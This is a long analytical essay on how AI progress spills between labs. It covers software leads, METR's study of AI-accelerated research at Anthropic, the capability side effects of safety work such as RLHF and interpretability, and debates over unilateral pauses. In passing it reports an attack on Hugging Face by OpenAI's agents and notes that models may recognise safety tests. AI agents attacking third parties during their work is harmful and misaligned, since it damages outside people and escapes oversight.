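In an extreme example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, though the compute figures for both models are speculative. OpenAI probably had better software than xAI. A month of ordinary progress is a much less likely explanation, because at that rate software would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, in a year.

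If OpenAI's software was five times as efficient as xAI's, xAI was close in capabilities but far behind in software. A fivefold improvement takes more than eight months if efficiency grows 10× a year, and about a year and a half if it grows 3× a year. xAI could make up the difference by using more compute. The previous tables measure leads in capabilities, and the leads in methods may be much longer, which would mean that labs share less than their similar scores suggest.

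Rivals can also use compute to make up for a delay. If software improves 3× a year, two months of lost progress amounts to a factor of $3^{2/12}$, so a lab could make up for it with about 20% more training compute. At 10× a year it would need 47% more, and at 50×, 92% more. Frontier developers have often more than doubled their training compute from one generation of models to the next, which is a larger increase than any of these, but a lab that can't get more chips would have to accept the delay.

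### Competition and spillovers

Economists have measured spillovers for companies in general. When a company does more research, others can learn from it, but they may also lose customers to its better products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, a study of American companies between 1981 and 2001. They judged how similar two companies' technology was by the kinds of patents they held, and how directly they competed by the industries in which they sold. This worked because some companies use similar technology without competing. IBM and Apple, for example, might hold similar patents while selling to different customers.

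Bloom and colleagues found that a company's market value rose when others with similar technology did more research, and fell when its direct competitors did. The first effect was much larger. They estimated that extra research returned about 55% to society as a whole and 21% to the company that paid for it. Lost business mostly moves money between companies, so it doesn't slow the technology down by itself, but it can if the company that loses customers has to cut its own research.

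Frontier AI labs work on very similar technology and sell to the same customers, so both effects are probably strong. But the study relied on companies that patented their inventions, and a patent has to describe the invention publicly. Frontier labs are more secretive, which should make spillovers smaller. The returns measure economic output and leave out any harm from reaching dangerous capabilities sooner.

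The evidence for AI is only indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three of them, driven by reasoning models. The speedup could be a large spillover from OpenAI and its o1 model, unless OpenAI's rivals were about to build reasoning models anyway.

An additional competitor may not even speed up the field. Competition attracts investment, as it did after ChatGPT, but it also divides researchers and chips among labs that hide their results from one another. If four equal labs share nothing and $\lambda$ is 0.5, each has a quarter of the research and advances at half the speed of one merged lab. Competition would have to quadruple total research just to make up for the split. If one of the four closed and the other three took over all its staff and compute, each would advance about 15%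 faster.

If the four labs shared everything, splitting resources among them would waste nothing, and closing one could not speed up the others. So the argument that competition wastes resources depends on how much the labs keep secret. It also depends on whether resources can move from one lab to another. Rivals can hire researchers in weeks, but a company that has stopped training new models may well keep its chips to serve its customers.

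More general research suggests that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that British companies patented most when competition was moderate and less when it was very weak or very strong. They argued that companies at about the same level innovate to get ahead of one another, while a company far behind may give up because it can't expect much profit from catching up. The top American labs are close enough together that competition mainly pushes them to innovate, but some smaller developers may already be too far behind to expect much profit from catching up. However, this is an analogy, and nobody has tested it on AI labs.

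### When AI does the research

AI developers increasingly use their own models to do research, which could change how much of their progress others can copy. METR studied this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It had access to internal test scores and data on training and compute, and it held about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length.

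METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that use of AI.

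The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Before the report came out, Benjamin Todd wrote more cautiously in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the guesses were right, the pace of progress would rise by much less than 12 times. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a fourfold increase in research input doubles the pace, and a 12-fold increase makes it about 3.5 times as fast. Researchers' work is also only part of that input, because they need compute for experiments.

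The effect on other labs depends on whether they can use the results. Suppose a lab with 30% of the field's research uses AI to quadruple its research input, with $\lambda$ still at 0.5. If it shares everything, the field's total input rises from 1 to 1.9 and every lab goes about 38% faster. If it shares nothing, it doubles its own pace and no other lab speeds up.

Sharing may decline for several reasons. Rivals often can't query or distil the models that do the research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rivals also can't hire an AI agent away from its developer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic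 had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If agents run most of the experiments, researchers who leave may also remember a smaller share of what the lab has learned.

Anthropic has already tried to keep some of these gains to itself. It used its right to redact METR's report to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company also planned to secretly limit how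 far rivals could use Claude Fable 5 to develop their own models. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

Some of the benefit will still reach others. Developers sell models that help with programming and experiments, and rivals' engineers can use them within the seller's terms. Even with the method blacked out, METR's public conclusion also shows every other lab that a large speed-up is probably possible, much as o1 showed that reasoning models were. Rivals are making similar progress, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although people remained central to the work. If all the leading labs speed up equally, none extends its lead over the others, but smaller developers without strong internal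 models fall behind.

If only one lab speeds up, its measured lead will understate how much the field's progress depends on it. Suppose two labs start level, and for a year one advances at twice the old pace while the other continues at the old pace. The slower lab ends the year at the level the faster one reached six months earlier, so it is six months behind. But it needs another 12 months to reach the faster lab's current level. If the faster lab stopped there, the frontier would stand still for a year, twice the length of its measured lead. Public scores can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead in this way, because its rivals also have unreleased models, and no outside group has published a comparable study of them.

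## What safety research and public evaluations add to capabilities

Some of the work that developers share comes from safety research. If a safety researcher finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably, the model also becomes more useful, and any developer can use the method once it is published. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

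### A test for side effects

Many measures of safety rise with general ability. For example, a model that classifies images more accurately also tends to be better at anomaly detection, or noticing when an image is unlike anything in its training data. A researcher could therefore report progress in safety just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't count this as a clear gain in safety, because a more capable model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

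They propose measuring two things: how much a method improves the safety measure, and how much it changes general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. The question is then whether safety improved by more than the change in capability would predict. They state this in words, but one way to write it is

$$\text{safety gain beyond capability} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the safety score, $\Delta C$ the change in capability, and $b$ the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. Suppose $b$ is 0.5. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 points of safety gets a result of 0, since any better classifier would have done the same. A method that adds 3 points of safety and leaves accuracy alone gets 3.

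Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors, easily passes this test because it lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training more expensive. Truthfulness is harder to classify because a model may give more true answers just because it has learned more facts. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to work on narrower goals, such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct).

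The test can miss side effects unrelated to the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example from their own work, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether a model behaves morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the team changed Hugging Face's Transformers library so that GPT-2 could generate text more efficiently. They list this as a contribution to capabilities, but a small one, because other tools were already about as fast.

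### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known disputed case. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

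Whether RLHF passes the test depends on what counts as capability. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though scores on some standard language benchmarks fell slightly. RLHF therefore had a large capabilities externality if capability means usefulness, but none if it means scores on those benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika count helpfulness and following instructions as general capabilities, and warn that training on what users prefer can make models more capable overall, because users prefer smarter models.

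Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he says he saw it as a first step towards more ambitious safety methods, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Those methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, and most researchers he talked to considered this impractical. He thought nobody would take the harder problems seriously until someone got the basic method working.

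One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic added that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, was trained for conversation, and showed the public how good language models had already become. He argued that people would have found this out by the time GPT-4 came out, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

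Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Using a very broad definition, the critic estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano found that figure plausible. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the critic assumed this money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does.

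These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two numbers are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks, but many people besides Christiano contributed to the method. None of these estimates is based on measurement.

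Part of the dispute is about what OpenAI would have used instead of RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which used reinforcement learning. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which reportedly went without RLHF for a few months and behaved much worse than ChatGPT. But people were guessing about how Sydney was trained, and another commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, a sign that Microsoft had trained it poorly. Comparing the two OpenAI models is also imperfect, because text-davinci-002 already learned from human ratings and text-davinci-003 may have had better data.

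Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but it also limits the benefits he can claim. If others would have built RLHF two years later, the benefit of his work is only two years of earlier safety research, and the harm is only two years of earlier use.

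Reinforcement learning is much more important to AI companies now than it was in early 2023. InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO, and DeepSeek's GRPO is a modified version of it. Reasoning models learn mostly from whether their answers are correct, not from human ratings, but the training process is otherwise similar. Early RLHF work may therefore have sped up the development of reasoning models too, an effect the 2023 estimates didn't include. However, PPO came from research on games and simulated robots, and companies had strong commercial reasons to try it on language models.

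Fixing a model's unwanted behaviour is now a normal part of product development. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model flattered them. Safety researchers study flattery because it suggests that a model has learned to seek approval at the expense of accuracy, while most customers find it annoying. When customers want the same thing as safety researchers, companies will probably pay for the work anyway, so an outside researcher who does it adds less to either safety or capabilities.

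### What H3 took from interpretability

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. In March 2022 Anthropic researchers published work on induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. The researchers presented what they called preliminary and indirect evidence that induction heads might explain most of a large model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

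Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve state-space models, a possible alternative to Transformers. A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and updates a summary $x$:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ represents the new token, $A$ determines what the model keeps from the old summary, and $B$ determines what it adds. Because the summary doesn't grow, long texts require much less computation than in a Transformer, where the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. But these models were worse than Transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

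The researchers tested existing state-space models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". The researchers justified these tasks by citing the Anthropic team's argument that the ability to solve them accounts for most learning from prompts. The models did badly, which suggested that they couldn't reliably store a token that follows a particular event or compare tokens that are far apart.

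H3, the new design, combines two state-space models to fix this. The first stores the last few tokens, so when the model reaches "2" it can detect that "a" came just before. A multiplication then passes the "2" to the second, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2".

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
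|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the perplexity gap between state-space models and the Transformer. When the researchers replaced two layers in both H3 and Gated State Spaces with ordinary attention, both hybrids beat the Transformer. But the H3 hybrid was only 0.2 points better than the Gated State Spaces hybrid, even though Gated State Spaces had done little better than chance on the induction head task. Most of the hybrids' improvement therefore came from the attention layers, at least for models of about 125 million parameters.

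The Anthropic work gave Fu and colleagues one of their two tests and a reason to think that recall and comparison matter. The other test, associative recall, was older, and the layer's basic structure came from linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness without the Anthropic paper, but they would have had less reason to build a new design around it.

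### Whether to publish such findings

H3 made a mostly theoretical worry concrete for safety researchers. In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant called interpretability research "net-bad", arguing that any discovery about how models work can serve either safety or capabilities, and that capabilities are easier to improve and have more people working on them. They wanted researchers to focus on narrower questions with an obvious safety use, such as how a model represents values.

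Another participant challenged the step from "easier" to "more affected". If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve may be extremely valuable. A third participant feared that barriers to publishing would damage a young academic field, and told junior researchers to worry less because a first paper is very unlikely to have any effect, good or bad.

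*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* asks whether interpretability findings could improve capabilities faster than they improve safety. One commenter accepted that researchers should hold back work they strongly suspect of advancing capabilities, but saw no reason for special caution about interpretability in general. As a compromise, others have proposed that researchers share sensitive findings only with people at various organisations who promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

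It is now harder to argue, as several people did in the 2023 discussions, that no capability gain from interpretability has lasted in large models. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's inventors, introduced Mamba, a state-space design that builds on H3 and that, like H3, was tested on an induction head task. IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is unclear how much the work on induction heads contributed to these models, since H3 was only one of Mamba's sources and hybrids of the older designs also did well.

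*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* goes further, saying that the study of attention has led to numerous fundamental improvements. One of its topics is attention sinks. The weights that a Transformer assigns to earlier tokens must add up to one, so when nothing is relevant the model often puts most of the weight on the first token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, include a learned adjustment that lets them pay almost no attention to any token. This research shows that understanding a model's internals can improve capabilities, but much of it came from people who wanted more efficient models, so it doesn't show that safety researchers were responsible for the improvements.

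### Publishing what models can do

The results of an evaluation may attract investment or help rivals decide what to try, even though the evaluation doesn't make the tested model more capable. Later in 2023 Christiano argued that researchers should publish more about their evaluations, including the test tasks, the results and some details of how they built the agents they tested (language models set up to carry out tasks in several steps). He had encouraged the work of ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR.

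He mainly argued that people prepare badly for risks they underestimate. A developer that thinks its model is harmless won't spend much on protecting it from theft. It may also run a safety test that a more capable model could recognise as a test. Governments also respond largely to what AI can visibly do. Developers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so he expected published results to inform outsiders more than the people speeding up progress. He guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

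Part of this estimate depends on the idea that faster progress now means slower progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements and the available chips sooner. For agents, Christiano guessed that a day of acceleration now would give back half a day later, though he found anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. A later day may also be worth more to safety research. If a share $r$ of the lost time comes back and a later day is worth $v$ of today's, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

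$$r\,v - 1.$$

With $r$ at 0.5, acceleration does no net harm if a later day is worth at least two days now, which is about the ratio Christiano guessed for technical research. If $r$ is only 0.2, a later day has to be worth at least five. The argument therefore depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured. But as one commenter pointed out, people who reject the argument can still support publishing evaluations, because better preparation may be worth the acceleration even if none of the time is regained later.

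Christiano also thought that better agents might improve safety, because they work through steps that people can read. A critic expected developers to train agents on whole tasks instead, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Christiano replied that such training would improve performance only marginally, at most, and that models would keep using steps people could at least superficially understand. R1-Zero's results suggest that he underestimated the effect on performance, at least in mathematics. He was closer on readability, since reasoning models still write out their steps, although these don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

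Another commenter worried that labs would compete for the best score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Someone else distinguished between testing an agent that people were about to build anyway, which adds little risk, and building a better one that nobody would otherwise have tried, which may give developers a new idea.

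Published tasks have become more useful to developers since then. An evaluator that releases hundreds of realistic tasks with automatic scorers may be giving developers reinforcement learning environments. Releasing them also makes later scores harder to trust, because a high score may reflect practice on those tasks. Evaluators can avoid both problems by keeping most tasks private and publishing a few examples with the results, but then other researchers can't fully check their work.

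Results for unreleased models can also alert rivals to advances they couldn't have tested themselves, as METR's report on Anthropic did. By Christiano's argument, publishing such results may still be worthwhile, because governments and the public would otherwise know even less than the rivals.

### AI systems that do safety research

Developers now use AI for some of their safety research. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model holds long conversations with another to look for deception and other bad behaviour, and a third model scores the results. To run such tests, models must plan, use software and judge evidence, and they need the same skills for capability research.

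This kind of progress is suspect under Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, since safety improves only because the models become more capable. Suppose a dangerous system is two years of research away, the safety work to control it also takes two years, and a treaty takes 18 months to negotiate. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, each takes one year, but the treaty still takes 18 months and comes too late. The balance would improve only if AI sped up safety work more than capability work, or if developers gave safety a larger share of their AI researchers.

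Automating research with AI could shift the balance toward either capabilities or safety. Capability research often has a clear score to improve, which makes it easier to automate than research into whether a model is hiding its intentions. But safety teams have been short of people, and AIs that do research could let a small team run far more experiments. A company that trains an AI to do safety research can usually assign it to capability research the next day, so the balance depends largely on how the company uses it.

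### Judging a planned publication

A researcher deciding whether to publish a safety method can run Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. If the method improves general performance, and the gain grows with model size, the side effect could be substantial. The researcher can also ask whether commercial teams are working on the same problem, and whether the code would be useful to people who don't care about the safety result. Someone who trains large models could probably spot uses that a safety researcher would miss.

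None of these checks would have predicted H3 in early 2022. The induction head paper described existing Transformers and offered no new training method, so there was nothing to compare on a capability benchmark. H3 came from other people working on a different kind of model. Even a researcher who can estimate what a method does today can't predict what every reader will build with it.

Past cases provide only weak reassurance. Suppose none of 50 similar papers led to a lasting capability gain. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance could still be as high as about 6%, because the probability of seeing no gains would then be $0.94^{50}$, or roughly 5%. Some gains would also go unnoticed inside companies that don't publish their methods. As a commenter on the H3 case noted, a single success could matter a great deal, so a long run of failures is little evidence about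 the average effect.

If the previous section's estimates for individual researchers are roughly right, a single paper by an average researcher probably speeds up the field by hours at most. The expected benefit to safety may be just as small, so the small speedup alone doesn't settle whether to publish. Seeing a specific way developers could use the finding is a much better reason to hold back than a general worry about the field. A researcher who sees one can publish the result without the code, share it with a few safety teams first, or wait until the method is no longer new.

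## Whether one developer's restraint slows the field

A researcher who holds back one paper gives up very little. A company that stops improving its models gives up a great deal, and many people in AI think it would achieve almost nothing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rivals are close behind.
2. They would do the same work anyway.
3. They may be less careful.
4. A company that stops loses its influence over how others build AI.

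If all four are true, stopping delays the field only a little and leaves the most powerful models in worse hands. Even people who want AI to slow down often accept this. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter about pacing AI, acknowledging the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

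Rivals are close behind. If public scores are a fair guide, a leading American company that stopped for a year would delay the frontier by one to six months. But several companies stopping together can delay the frontier even when any one of them stopping alone would not. Suppose three labs are level, a fourth is seven months behind, and no lab copies another. If one of the three stops for a year, the other two carry on and the frontier is not delayed. If all three stop, the frontier stands still for seven months until the fourth lab catches up.

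### What "someone else would" leaves out

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876, so without Bell the world would have had the telephone at about the same time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone took notice until three botanists reported similar results in 1900, 34 years later. Even when someone else would have made a discovery, they might have made it much later, and the date is what matters to anyone worried about preparation time.

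Most AI research is probably more like the telephone, because thousands of people work on the same problems and growing compute makes good methods harder to miss. But others fully replace a developer's withheld work only if the field reaches the same point on the same date. If it gets there a few months later, that delay is the counterfactual effect of the developer's restraint.

When a company stops training new models, its customers can switch to rivals within days, and their money then funds the rivals' research. Staff and rented chips soon follow if the company lets them go, so a company that wants its pause to slow the field should keep both. It is hardest to predict how soon rivals will arrive at the company's research ideas, since a rival may already be working on one and may not think of another for years.

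The same distinction applies to an employee who quits. The employer will usually hire somebody else, but that person often comes from another AI lab, which then has a vacancy of its own. The chain ends when a lab leaves a post empty or hires somebody from outside the field. With ordinary supply and demand, the number of researchers the field loses when one of them leaves is about

$$\frac{d}{d+s},$$

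where $d$ is the percentage by which labs cut their hiring when pay rises by 1%, and $s$ is the percentage by which the supply of qualified people grows. If the two are equal, the field loses half a researcher. If hardly anyone outside the field can do the job, $s$ is close to 0 and it loses almost a whole one. If labs will pay almost anything to fill the post, $d$ is close to 0 and it loses almost nobody. Frontier labs may be in both situations at once, and nobody has measured either number for them. For someone who works on safety, the formula gives the loss to safety research instead.

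It also covers only labour. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Anthropic could hire another researcher, but a new hire who stayed quiet would not have attracted the same attention. The writer Jasmine Sun recalls in Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk* that the post spread far beyond the AI world, with the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers posting about it. Public anger about data centres and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had already made people receptive, so it is hard to tell how much Coxon added.

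### Anthropic's reasons for staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a company worried about AI should build it. He writes that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology, so a careful developer can reduce the danger from the whole industry. Others can adopt its published safety methods. It can also start a "race to the top", his term for competition that pushes rivals to copy responsible practices. He gives an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

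This is some evidence for the fourth premise, although it comes from the person with the strongest motive to believe it. Amodei also admits that, although a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic's success induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the company could encourage the better practices from second place.

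Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes, but he doesn't say what evidence would change that belief.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

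The new condition makes sense if the futility argument is right, because a company without a lead can barely delay the frontier. It also makes a pause unlikely, because leads among the top American companies have been short. If Amodei is right that companies copy each other's responsible practices, they may also copy a decision to drop one.

OpenAI had already made such an exception. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety rules under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When several companies have rules like this, one careless release can weaken the commitments of all the others.

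It is also unclear how much more careful any one developer is than the others. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't establish whether it was safe, but also that OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security. The release supports the premise that rivals are careless. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei's first essay on the subject, acknowledges that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A difference in care also matters only if it changes who builds the most dangerous model. If a careful company is two months ahead of three careless ones, the world gets two months of better behaviour and then faces the same danger.

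The critic Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic's arguments mainly serve Anthropic. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* (June 2026), he accuses the company of wanting to have it both ways, by talking about the option of a pause while using the "least cautious actors" as a reason to carry on. Anthropic has since accepted some limits on itself, so his charge that its rhetoric requires no sacrifice is now less fair, but it hasn't stopped developing more capable models.

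### Whether AI is an arms race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, answered an earlier version of the futility argument. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had listed reasons to dislike the idea of slowing down, including that people worried about safety would mostly slow down the United States, and less cautious people elsewhere would then win the arms race. Grace replied that AI need not be an arms race. In an arms race, the winner gets something worth having. If hurrying makes it likely that AI destroys everyone, including whoever builds it first, each side may do better by slowing down even if the other doesn't.

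Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Say that winning is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 20, and a disaster costs everyone 200. If two countries race, each wins half the time, but there is a 40% chance of disaster. Each can expect

$$0.6 \times 60 - 0.4 \times 200 = -44.$$

If one country slows down, the other wins for certain. If the winner then feels less pressure and takes more care, halving the risk to 20%, the slower country's expected payoff is $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 200 = -24$, which is better than it would get by racing. But if the winner hurries just as much and the risk stays at 40%, the slower country's expected payoff is $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 200 = -68$, and it would have done better to race.

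Grace is right that a race isn't automatically the best choice. The best choice depends on whether one side's restraint makes the other side's work safer. It might if rivals hurry mostly because they are afraid of losing, but it probably won't if they hurry because they think the risk is small, since they would then have no reason to use the extra time.

Researchers have also held back from promising work before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year. But those biologists were not giving up billions of dollars in sales, and waiting a few months did most of them little harm.

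### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Alexander returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026 with a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in a reply, SURA is the view that a company that takes the danger seriously has to stop, its worried employees have to quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country has to restrict AI. They must do so whatever their rivals do, and they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

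Alexander is open to slowing down. Earlier in the year he had written a dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead and a supporter tries in vain to explain that the pause would cover both countries. In "Against SURA" he calls an international pause Plan A. He thinks it is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so he wants to keep a Plan C in reserve. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care most about safety extend their lead as far as they can, then agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerously superhuman. They use the pause to make one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

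If those companies and their most worried staff have already left the race, there is nobody to carry out Plan C. Mowshowitz considers this trade-off Alexander's strongest point and accepts it for the world as a whole. He doesn't think it settles what any one person should do, because someone who quits and explains why may help both plans. He also rejects the excuse that someone else will do the work if you don't, and writes that you need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

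Part of this disagreement is moral. A person can accept that another developer would do the same work and still refuse to do it. Few people would excuse a hired killer because his client could have hired someone else. Mowshowitz doesn't treat this objection as absolute, and allows that large enough benefits could justify the work.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in shortened form, Alexander says a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe and assumed such a plan would cut it by a little more than half. His figure is therefore a guess based on another guess rather than an estimate of how likely each step is to succeed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he found it extremely wild to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. With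 the leads measured so far, a lab would have about two months for the most important safety work in Plan C.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C is the same as the nationalist case for American dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to get there first. Alexander used to defend methods, such as open debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, but racing works equally well for both, and every company can believe it is the good one. In the reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander insists that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

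That is a large concession, because Plan C needs competitors to stop together when they have the most to lose by stopping. If they can't manage a limited pause in 2026, it isn't obvious why they would manage one when each believes it is months away from the most valuable product ever made. But the danger would be easier to see by then, and fear may make the companies more willing to cooperate.

### When a conditional pause pays

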